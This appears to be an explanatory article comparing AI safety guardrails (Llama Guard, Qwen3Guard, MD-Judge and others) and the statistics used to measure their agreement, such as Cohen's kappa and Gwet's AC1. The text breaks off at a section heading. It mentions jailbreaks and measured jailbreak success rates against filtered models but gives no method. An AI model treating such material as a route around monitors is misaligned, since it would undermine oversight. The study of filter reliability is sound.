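# Do AI safety filters agree with one another and with human judgement?

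## What is a guardrail, and why compare the verdicts of several?

A guardrail, or safety filter, is a classifier that labels the text entering or leaving a large language model as safe or unsafe. It is separate from the model it protects, usually much smaller, and often made by a different company. Developers use guardrails in addition to safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. When a guardrail labels a message unsafe, the application can block it, replace it with a standard refusal, or send it to a person for review.

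Meta, Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and many smaller organisations now offer such filters. They are all meant to do the same job, so one might expect them to reach the same verdict on the same text most of the time, and for most people to share that verdict. Whether they do is a fairly new research question. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, knew of no earlier work that had systematically assessed how far these systems agree with one another and with human judgement.

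### Where a guardrail sits

An input filter checks the user's prompt before the main model receives it. An output filter checks the model's response before the user receives it, and an application can run both. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first guardrail, distinguishes the two tasks because users mostly ask for information and AI assistants mostly provide it. Llama Guard uses one model for both and changes only the wording of the instruction. An output filter usually needs the user's prompt as well, because it can't judge a reply such as "yes, twice that amount is fine" without the question.

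Most output filters need the complete response, which is awkward for chat applications that display text as the model produces it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) therefore presents a variant of its filter that updates its label with each new token (a word or fragment of a word).

How much protection a filter adds depends on the filter and the attack. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) placed their own guardrail in front of users and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. The success rate fell from 79.8% to 2.4%.

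A pretraining filter is a word list or classifier that removes text from a training corpus before a developer trains a model on it. These filters matter here mainly because Stranisci and colleagues audited four of them alongside three guardrails.

### From text to verdict

A filter first gives the text a score or generates a short label for it. A rule chosen by whoever runs the filter then converts that output into a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".

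Llama Guard illustrates the whole path from a definition of harm to a verdict. Inan and colleagues began with a harm taxonomy, a list of the harm categories a filter should detect, and guidelines that separate acceptable from unacceptable text in each category. Their first taxonomy had six categories, including violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning. The filter receives the taxonomy and guidelines together with the conversation. It generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the word is "unsafe", a second line with the codes of the violated categories. Like any language model, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as the score. A text counts as unsafe if its score is above a threshold, so a text that scores 0.4 is safe at a threshold of 0.5 and unsafe at 0.3. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page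 describes the same procedure for a later version.

"Unsafe" in this scheme means only that the text violates something on the list. For some harmful training examples, Meta's researchers deleted every violated category from the filter's input and changed the correct label to "safe".

Google's ShieldGemma reaches its score a little differently. The filter's input contains one policy, for instance the one against hate speech, and a question whether the text violates it. The ShieldGemma Team at Google (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, computes the score from the likelihoods of the two possible answers:

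score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood of the answer token, and T and α are settings that control how close the score can get to 0 or 1. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values in Google's published tests, the formula reduces to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.60, the score is 0.33. Raising α to 0.1 moves it to 0.36, since a larger α pulls every score towards one half. To get a single verdict for the text, Google takes the highest score across the harm types, so violating one policy is enough to get the text flagged.

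Other filters return text that a program has to interpret. The main variant of Qwen3Guard writes out a safety label and a harm category, and *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, extracts both by pattern matching. Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's policy. To assign this label, the Qwen Team trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair was strict and the other permissive, and marked a text as controversial when their predictions conflicted.

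An application that must either block or allow a message has to reduce Qwen3Guard's three labels to two. Strict mode, as the Qwen Team calls it, counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 filters and used strict mode, which raised the share of unsafe texts that Qwen3Guard caught from 47% to 84%. The study also excluded outputs that were errors rather than labels. Both decisions affect a filter's recorded verdicts, although neither is part of the filter itself.

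### Four kinds of filter

Some moderation services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, run on the provider's servers. The customer sends text through an API and receives scores or labels. Kumar, Birur and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing product, describe such services as efficient but often opaque in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025). Inan and colleagues (2023) objected that each service enforced a fixed policy and that customers could not retrain the service for their own purposes.

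Small fine-tuned classifiers are the older technology. They typically build on BERT, a compact language model suited to classification, and many were trained on social media comments, where the main problem is abuse rather than, say, instructions for a cyberattack. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) tested several on 40 datasets and found them poorly suited to checking prompts but more competitive on conversations. On conversations, one classifier with 0.11 billion parameters performed almost as well as the original Llama Guard, which has 6.74 billion.

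Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned as a guardrail, the type that dominates current research. Developers make these guardrails by further training a general model, typically with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. Most of these models take a policy as part of their input.

Developers can also skip the fine-tuning and instruct a general model to do the labelling. A general model used this way is called an LLM judge. Bassani and Sanchez gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, the written policy of MD-Judge, a guardrail made by fine-tuning a model of the same family for safety labelling. The chat model often outperformed MD-Judge. However, large judges are expensive and slow. Kuamr and colleagues estimated that guardrails of this type are roughly five to ten times slower than classifier-based systems.

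### The systems that recur

Five filters with downloadable weights turn up again and again in comparisons.

| System | Developer and size | Harm taxonomy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta, 8 billion parameters | 14 categories aligned with the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium | Microsoft |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI, 7 billion | 13 subcategories under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses | Rao and colleagues |
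| ShieldGemma | Google, 2, 9 or 27 billion | Six harm types: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, obscenity and profanity | ShieldGemma Team |
| MD-Judge v0.1 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 7 billion | 66 categories grouped into 16 tasks and six domains | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba, 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Nine categories, including politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and (for prompts only) jailbreaks | Qwen Team |

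Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *SALAD-Bench*, built the MD-Judge filter to score their safety benchmark of the same name. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard label harmful prompts, harmful responses, and whether each response is a refusal.

Three API services also recur. In 2023, OpenAI's moderation endpoint was a GPT-based classifier with eleven categories, several of them for hate and harassment. The French developer Mistral AI also runs a moderation endpoint, which is distinct from Mistral-7B, the open model that WildGuard and MD-Judge v0.1 are built on. Google's Perspective API, which predates chatbots, scores the toxicity of online comments. Inan and colleagues noted that it had no category for illegal weapons or self-harm.

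Several of these names now cover more than one model. Meta has followed Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. NVIDIA, which hosts Llama Guard 4, says it handles images as well as text. A later version of MD-Judge uses a different base model, InternLM2, and Harsh and colleagues list 16 categories for it. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) is an image filter, so it does not replace the text version. OpenAI has added gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable filter with 20 billion parameters that lets developers supply their own policy.

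Two studies both report figures for "Llama Guard" and "MD-Judge", but the figures describe different models because the studies tested different versions. Stranisci and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge v0.1 for their audit of June 2026. Two months earlier, Harsh and colleagues had published results for Llama Guard 4 and the newer MD-Judge.

### Two ways of being wrong

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that the filter labels unsafe. Rao and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks "How to kill a Python process?", meaning how to stop a running program. A filter that reacts to the word "kill" may block the question. A false negative is a harmful text that the filter labels safe. For example, a filter might allow a question about how to secretly read a partner's private messages because the user presents it as concern for the partner's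 safety.

A filter's false-negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it passes, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text generally reduces the false-negative rate and raises the false-positive rate. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard in strict mode missed 16% of the unsafe texts, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%. Calculating from their published precision and recall, Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of the safe texts and gpt-oss-safeguard about 7%. Harsh and colleagues consider missed harm the more serious error and rank the filters accordingly. A company whose customers ask many innocent medical questions might well prefer the reverse order.

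Both rates also assume that somebody knows which texts are harmful. All the safe texts in that benchmark, and most of the unsafe ones, come from a dataset that includes scores from Perspective API. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text unsafe if the highest of its seven scores was above 0.5. So for 67,521 of their 79,331 texts, the reference label, which is treated as correct, comes from another filter's scores. When one of the 14 filters makes an "error" on these texts, it is disagreeing with Perspective.

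### What depends on the comparison

A developer may replace one guardrail with another because it is cheaper, faster or newer. If the two give nearly the same verdicts, users will hardly notice. Otherwise, some requests that used to go through will fail, and vice versa, even though the main model and the company's stated policy have not changed.

Researchers also use filters to score many of the tests that measure how safe a language model is. Li and colleagues, for example, used MD-Judge both to decide which responses were unsafe and to help choose the questions. From about 240,000 candidates, each a harmful question reworked with an attack method, they kept the 5,000 that drew the highest share of unsafe responses, as scored by their own evaluator. A different filter could have changed both the questions and the resulting safety rates. Filters can also be used in training, as when the Qwen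 Team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the feedback signal for making another model safer.

Engineers also stack filters, running two or more on the same text and blocking it if any of them returns "unsafe". This only helps if the second filter catches harmful texts that the first one misses. WildGuard and MD-Judge v0.1 share a base model, and GPT-4 helped prepare part of the training data for both. Li and colleagues had it label the attack-enhanced examples, and Rao and colleagues used it to check and sort synthetic responses. Filters with this much in common could plausibly fail on the same texts. Their separate accuracy figures would not show this, since two filters that each miss a fifth of all harmful texts may be missing the same fifth or two entirely different ones. Checking this requires comparing their verdicts text by text.

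## How is agreement measured, and when does the number mislead?

When two filters label the same texts safe or unsafe, comparing their verdicts gives four counts: the texts both flag, the texts only the first flags, the texts only the second flags, and the texts neither flags. An agreement statistic reduces these counts to one number, which can discard much of the information in them.

Two hypothetical filters, A and B, label the same 1,000 texts. Each flags 100 texts, 60 of which the other also flags.

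| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A: safe | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of texts on which the two filters give the same verdict. Here it is (60 + 860) / 1,000, or 92%.

### From raw agreement to Cohen's kappa

Of the 920 agreements, 860 are texts that neither filter flagged. Two filters can easily agree on harmless text even if they have nothing else in common. A program that ignored the text and flagged 10% of everything at random would, on average, flag 10 of the 100 texts that A flags and pass 810 of the 900 that A passes. It would therefore agree with A on 820 texts, or 82%, only ten points below B's 92%.

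The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds the agreement that two unrelated raters would reach:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If filter A flags a share p_A of the texts and filter B a share p_B, then

chance agreement = p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B)

In the example, each filter flags 10% of texts. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would flag a text with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9, so they would agree on 0.82 of texts. They actually agree on 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. This means that their agreement above the level expected from unrelated filters is a little over half of the maximum possible. Kappa is 1 when the verdicts are identical, 0 when the filters agree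 as often as unrelated filters would, and negative when they agree less often than that.

"Chance" is a loose word here, because neither filter is guessing. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, nobody observes chance agreement. It is calculated from a model of how the raters would assign labels if the agreement of interest were absent. Cohen's model keeps each rater's flag rate but treats their verdicts on individual texts as independent. Other statistics use the same general formula with a different model of chance, and most disputes about agreement statistics are about which model to use.

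### The same 92% with a different flag rate

Now suppose that A and B label another 1,000 texts and each flags 500. Both flag 460, neither flags another 460, and each flags 40 that the other passes, so they again disagree on 80. Raw agreement is still 92%, but chance agreement has dropped to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84.

Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreements to those expected by chance. Two unrelated filters that each flag half of 1,000 texts would be expected to disagree on 500, so a pair with those flag rates that disagrees on 80 has a kappa of 0.84. At flag rates of 10%, the expected number falls to 180, and the same 80 disagreements give a kappa of only 0.56.

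Statisticians call this the prevalence effect, since it depends on how common the "unsafe" label is in the sample. It can be much larger than in the invented case. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because 52 of these agreements were "yes" and one was "no". Changing the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", while keeping the same seven disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77.

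Kappa is not useful when one rater gives every item the same label. If filter A passes all 1,000 texts and filter B flags just one, they agree on 99.9%. The agreement expected by chance is also 99.9%, so kappa is exactly 0. A similar problem arose in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media commentary. Two annotators checked samples of the study's output, and most items were correct. In some subsets, one annotator gave every item the same label, and kappa was 0.000 despite high raw agreement.

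### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet regards such results as a defect of kappa. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1 as a more stable alternative. It has the same form as kappa with another term for chance:

AC1 = (observed agreement − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π)

and π is the average of the two flag rates. In the first example π is 0.1, γ is 0.18, and AC1 is 0.74 / 0.82, or about 0.90. In the example with half the texts flagged, γ is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa. So as unsafe texts become rarer and raw agreement stays put, kappa falls from 0.84 to 0.56 while AC1 rises from 0.84 to 0.90.

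The reason is Gwet's model of chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises Gwet's objection that kappa's chance term uses all the ratings, as if raters had assigned every one at random. Gwet instead assumes that a rater is certain about some texts and flips a fair coin for the others. When at least one of the two raters flips a coin, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of texts that involve a coin flip.

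Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet approximates it as 4π(1 − π), reasoning that an even mix of labels may be a sign of guessing. This gives 36% in the first example. When half the texts are flagged, it gives 100%, which is hard to believe for two filters that agree on 92% of texts.

Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that γ, which equals 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two unrelated raters with the same flag rate π *disagree*. In the first example, kappa subtracts the expected agreement of 0.82, whereas AC1 subtracts the expected disagreement of 0.18. This is why prevalence pushes the two coefficients in opposite directions.

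### Which one should a study report?

Those who favour AC1 start from cases like the ophthalmology example, where the raters agree on nearly everything and seem to be doing their job, but a kappa of 0.18 would lead most readers to think otherwise. They can also cite simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022). According to *Multi-Label Agreement*, these showed that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and the three researchers recommend AC1 for small samples with very uneven labels.

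However, Vach and Gerke show that AC1 can be high when the raters have almost nothing in common. In their example, applied to filters, A and B each flag 100 of 1,000 texts, and no text is flagged by both. They agree on 80% of the texts, the lowest figure possible at these flag rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. Two programs that each flagged a random 1% of texts would agree on about 98% of them, and AC1 would also be about 0.98. A filter's job is to pick out texts that are usually rare, so this looks like a more serious flaw than a low kappa.

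Some of the evidence cited against kappa is also weaker than it appears. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared many coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and concluded that kappa is a poor estimator of agreement and AC1 a good one. Its benchmark was a coefficient called G, which is twice the raw agreement minus 1. Any statistic that corrects for prevalence must differ from that benchmark. Vach and Gerke object similarly to Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased, because the "true value" in that comparison comes from the framework Gwet used to derive AC1.

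Kappa's defenders also argue that the paradoxical cases come from samples with too little variety. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that high reliability is very hard to achieve, with any measure, when the subjects are very alike. On this view, kappa is low in a sample of almost entirely harmless text because the raters had few opportunities to show that they can tell harmful text from harmless.

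This reply seems right for guardrails, though a low kappa from such a sample isn't evidence of poor filters either. Much of the difficulty disappears if the study also reports the overlap, meaning the share of texts flagged by one filter that the other also flags. In the first example, each filter flags 60% of what the other flags. In Vach and Gerke's case the figure is 0%, which is clearly poor agreement. Adding more texts that both filters pass changes raw agreement, kappa and AC1, but not the overlap.

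### Unequal flag rates put a ceiling on kappa

So far A and B have flagged equally many texts. Real filters often don't, and then kappa can't reach 1.

Suppose A flags 50 of the 1,000 texts and B flags 200, including all 50 that A flags. The filters agree on the 50 texts both flag and the 800 neither flags, so raw agreement is 85%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.77, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35. Kappa can't be higher with these flag rates because the two sets of flagged texts already overlap as much as possible. In general, the highest possible raw agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two flag rates, and putting that value into the formula gives the highest possible kappa.

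A and B might rank all 1,000 texts in the same order of harmfulness and differ only in their thresholds. Raising B's threshold until B flagged 50 texts would then raise kappa from 0.35 to 1. Switching Qwen3Guard between its strict and loose modes also changes its flag rate, so it can change kappa even though the model stays the same.

Gaps of this size do occur. In Harsh and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3Guard flagged 46% of safe texts and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 7%. At those rates, kappa between the two on those texts could not exceed roughly 0.16, even if Qwen3Guard flagged every text that gpt-oss-safeguard did.

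Cohen suggested dividing kappa by its ceiling, which would turn the 0.35 into 1. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* notes that later researchers forgot this correction, and in its own tests the correction seemed to make kappa behave worse overall. For filters, the corrected figure helps diagnose whether they differ in strictness or in which texts they rank as worst. It shouldn't replace the ordinary kappa, though, because the filters still disagree on the 150 messages that B blocks and A passes, and that disagreement affects users whatever its cause.

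### More than two raters, and scores instead of verdicts

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters. For each text, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree. With three filters, this share is 1 if all three give the same verdict and 1/3 if the vote is two to one. The observed agreement is the average of this share over all texts. Chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the flag rate pooled across all raters.

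Suppose three filters all flag the same 50 texts and all pass the same 850. They split on the other 100, with two filters flagging 50 of them and one filter flagging the other 50. The observed agreement is 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.933. The filters give 300 flags in 3,000 verdicts, so the flag rate p is 0.1 and chance agreement is 0.82. Fleiss's kappa is about 0.63.

For two raters, Fleiss's kappa equals an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa. Fleiss's kappa pools the raters' flag rates, so it differs from Cohen's kappa whenever those rates differ. A single figure for three filters can also hide an outlier, since two filters that nearly always agree and a third that often disagrees with them may get the same score as three that all disagree with one another equally often. Stranisci and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing Cohen's kappa for every pair among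 their seven systems.

Krippendorff's alpha is defined as 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). For safe/unsafe verdicts, it is almost identical to Fleiss's kappa when the sample is large and no verdicts are missing. Its advantage is that it can handle texts that some raters skipped, for instance because a filter returned an error, and can count some disagreements as smaller than others. A study could treat "controversial" as halfway between "safe" and "unsafe", so that a filter answering "controversial" would only half disagree with one answering "unsafe".

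Researchers can also correlate the scores behind the verdicts. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship between two filters' scores is to a straight line, while Spearman's compares only the order in which the filters rank the texts. Both can be perfect even when the verdicts disagree. If filter B's score is always half of filter A's, and both flag texts scoring above 0.5, both correlations are 1. But B's score never exceeds 0.5, so B flags nothing and kappa is 0. Spearman's correlation can also be low when the verdicts agree, because the filters rank thousands of harmless texts differently, at scores such as 0.01 and 0.03 that no sensible threshold would separate.

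### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Papers often describe kappa values in words, using labels that nearly always come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977).

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 |
| Substantial | Above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
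| Slight | From zero up to 0.20 |
| Poor | Negative |

Landis and Koch gave no derivation for these bands. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In it, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, reviewed the same patient records and sorted the patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of the 69 New Orleans patients. Kappa, calculated from the published table, is about 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients, both in the "fair" band.

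That exercise doesn't establish how much agreement two safety filters need. The bands also don't account for prevalence. In the invented examples above, 80 disagreements in 1,000 texts count as "moderate" agreement when the filters flag a tenth of the texts and "almost perfect" when they flag half.

Authors don't apply the labels consistently either. Stranisci and colleagues call a kappa of 0.340 between two guardrails moderate, although it falls in Landis and Koch's "fair" band. More often, authors apply the bands, which were meant for kappa, to AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, did this in a study of personality disorder diagnoses, and Vach and Gerke report that many others followed. Vach and Gerke consider this a mistake because AC1 is usually higher than kappa on the same data, often much higher.

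The choice of statistic can change how the same decisions are rated, as a hospital audit of catheter use shows. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one rater agreed with a senior colleague on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions, close to the 92% of the invented filters. Kappa was 0.630, which is "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, while AC1 was 0.885, which is "almost perfect".

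### Samples enriched with difficult texts

Unsafe text is rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample may contain too few cases to study. Researchers therefore enrich their samples with texts that some system has already flagged, borderline texts, or texts on which filters disagree. This changes every agreement figure. Adding unsafe texts tends to raise kappa because it brings the flag rate closer to one half, while adding borderline texts lowers kappa because it increases the number of disagreements.

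The data in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) illustrate both effects unusually well. Two co-authors labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky as safe or unsafe, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. The posts came in four sets of 1,000: a random sample, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets. The paper reports a kappa of 0.813 for the labelling. It doesn't give a kappa for each set, but the number of disagreements and the final share of unsafe posts in a set limit how high its kappa can have been.

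| Set | Finally judged unsafe | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 96.9% | At most 0.62 |
| Labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | 83.7% | At most 0.57 |
| Similar but unlabelled | 34.6% | 88.0% | At most 0.76 |
| Verified organisations | 0.0% | 100.0% | Undefined |
| All four together | 30.3% | 92.2% | 0.81 |

On the random posts, for example, the two annotators disagreed about 31 posts and both flagged at most 27, the number that ended up labelled unsafe. For the organisations' posts, observed and chance agreement are both 1, so the formula divides zero by zero and the result is undefined.

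The same two people, using the same definitions, thus have a higher kappa on the whole collection than on any part of it for which kappa can be calculated. This happens because pooling mixes a mostly unsafe set with an entirely safe one. Posts in the two sets are comparatively easy to tell apart, and these easy cases lower chance agreement to about 58%. The kappa of 0.813 is correct for the collection, but it is too high as an estimate of how well the two people would agree on ordinary Bluesky posts.

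AC1 has the opposite weakness on such data. Majumdar and colleagues used it to compare AI models with one another and found very high agreement on the random posts, which they attributed largely to the amount of safe content.

Selecting texts by the verdicts being compared distorts the figure most. In the first example, if a researcher studied only the 140 texts that A or B flagged, leaving out the 860 that neither flagged, raw agreement would be 60 out of 140, or 43%. Chance agreement would be 59%, and kappa would fall from 0.56 to −0.40, even though both filters' verdicts were unchanged.

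Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between guardrails on all the sentences in their audit, and again on only those that at least one pretraining filter had flagged. For one pair of guardrails, kappa was 0.604 on the full set and 0.651 on the flagged sentences. For human annotation, they drew 500 sentences and deliberately included extra cases on which the systems disagreed. The two annotators agreed on 85% of the 500, with a kappa of 0.46. Their rate of agreement on a random sample of web text is unknown.

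If one study reports a kappa of 0.81 and another reports 0.46, we can't conclude that the first study's raters agree more, even if both studies had people label harmful text. The difference might come from the raters, the definitions of harm or the choice of texts. To rank two pairs of raters, a researcher needs both pairs to label the same sample.

### What a sound report contains

The full two-by-two table for each pair of filters, or for each filter and annotator, is the most useful result a study can publish. From its four counts, a reader can calculate raw agreement, kappa, AC1, the overlap of flagged texts and the maximum possible kappa, and can see how often each one flagged a text that the other did not. If space is short, the two flag rates and the raw agreement are enough to reconstruct the table, but kappa alone is not.

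Researchers also have to report how they chose the texts. If they oversampled some kinds of text, they should give the sampling rate for each kind so that anyone can reweight the results to match the original mix. They should also report the filters' versions and thresholds, and how they treated labels such as "controversial", since all of these affect the flag rate.

Each coefficient needs a confidence interval, which is usually calculated with the bootstrap. A program draws texts from the sample at random, with replacement, until it has a new sample of the same size, and then recalculates kappa. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Stranisci and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions and drew whole documents instead of single sentences, which is sensible because sentences from the same document tend to be similar. Gwet warns in *Large Sample Variance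 of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the variance formula for Fleiss's kappa in several software packages is not valid for constructing confidence intervals.

The intervals can be wide even when the sample seems large. For the 1,000 texts in the first example, a standard approximation gives an interval for kappa of about 0.47 to 0.64. With 100 texts in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.28 to 0.83, which overlaps four of Landis and Koch's six bands.

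## How often do guardrails agree with one another?

In the studies that have calculated it, Cohen's kappa between two dedicated guardrails ranges from about 0.30 to 0.66, but these studies cover only six pairs. Stranisci and colleagues measured three pairs on sentences from the web. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, measured the other three on language models' answers to harmful questions. Llama Guard 3, the only filter in both studies, agreed poorly with the other two guardrails on the web sentences but was in the pair that agreed most in the benchmark.

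### Seven systems on web sentences

Stranisci and colleagues started from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept 102,727 English documents and extracted sentences that mention gender or regional origin, because they mainly wanted to know whether filters remove text about marginalised groups. They ran three guardrails on these sentences (Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge v0.1 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard) and four pretraining filters:

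- Hatebase, a list of mostly racial and misogynist slurs
- Shutterstock, a list of sexual vocabulary that developers used to clean the C4 training corpus
- Dolma, a small classifier trained on the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments
- HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained on posts from Reddit communities that were banned for abuse

The kappas between the guardrails, and between each guardrail and the sexual-vocabulary list, were as follows.

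| | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 0.340 | | |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.301 | 0.604 | |
| Sexual-vocabulary list | 0.249 | 0.498 | 0.504 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agree more closely with the word list than with Llama Guard. This is surprising because the list rejects any sentence containing one of its terms, whatever the context. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that guardrail decisions are strongly associated with lexical cues. But sexual web text tends to contain sexual words, so a guardrail that interpreted every sentence correctly and had a policy against sexual content would also agree with the list fairly often. Testing whether guardrails respond to the words or to the meaning would require sentences that use the listed words innocently, such as in medical advice, and sexual sentences without those words.

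The guardrails agreed only weakly with the other three pretraining filters. HateBERT could not have agreed more strongly, because it flagged about 0.1% of the sentences mentioning cisgender people while Llama Guard flagged 21.5%, and at those rates kappa can't exceed 0.01.

Unequal flag rates also account for some of the disagreement between Llama Guard and the other guardrails. On the same sentences, MD-Judge flagged 33.0% and Qwen3Guard 43.6%. Given such rates, kappa can be at most about 0.52 for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, and about 0.78 for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

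### Sentences that every pretraining filter passed

The audit also examined 257,210 sentences that none of the four pretraining filters had flagged. Each guardrail labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe, or 1.5% to 4.2%. The guardrails assigned very different categories.

| Guardrail | Most frequent categories, as a share of its unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Intellectual property 34.7%, privacy 33.9%, indiscriminate weapons 6.7% |
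| MD-Judge | Representation and toxicity 75.1%, socioeconomic harms 11.8%, information and safety 9.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | Non-violent illegal acts 24.0%, politically sensitive topics 22.8%, sexual content 19.7%, unethical acts 17.1% |

Guardrails that assign different labels may still flag the same sentences. For example, one could flag an advertisement as sexual content and another could flag it as toxicity. However, the published kappas show that MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, the best-matched pair in the audit, agree less on the sentences that simpler pretraining filters miss, which is where a guardrail has most to add. Their kappa is 0.651 on the sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged, but 0.604 on all the sentences together. Pooling often-flagged and rarely flagged texts tends to raise kappa, as it did with the Bluesky posts. Here it lowered kappa, so the pair's kappa on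 the sentences that the pretraining filters had passed must be below 0.604.

### How much weight the audit can bear

Every guardrail received each web sentence as if a user had typed it to a chatbot. Many of the sentences are odd prompts, such as an advertisement for cannabis gummies and a description of how doctors examine warts. Developers trained the guardrails on conversations, in which a prompt usually asks for something, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in how the filters interpret the supposed user's intent. The audit therefore shows how guardrails treat text about people, but it is weaker evidence about real prompts, and it did not test model responses.

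Stranisci and colleagues also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. This choice determines whether the guardrails agree on three of their examples. Llama Guard and MD-Judge both flagged the gummies advertisement and an escort's advertisement, and Qwen3Guard labelled both controversial, so all three guardrails count as agreeing. Llama Guard and MD-Judge passed the wart sentence, but Qwen3Guard labelled it controversial, so the guardrails count as disagreeing. Counting "controversial" as safe would reverse all three results.

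The stated sample sizes don't add up. The paper reports 72,659 flagged and 257,210 unflagged sentences, a total of 329,869, but gives the size of the combined set as 308,308. It also uses 72,659 for both the number of flagged sentences and the number of documents they came from. The 7% discrepancy is unlikely to change the kappas much, but it leaves some doubt about which sentences they were calculated from.

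The make-up of the sample probably matters more. Over a fifth of the sentences had already triggered at least one of four pretraining filters. The sexual-vocabulary list flagged by far the most, including 48.5% of the cisgender mentions in that group, about twice as many as the Dolma classifier. The kappa of 0.604 may therefore mostly reflect agreement about sexual content.

The two guardrails that agree best, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, are both Chinese. The audit describes its guardrails as products of organisations on three continents, but this pair's agreement is less impressive than agreement between guardrails from different continents would be.

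### Three guardrails on model answers

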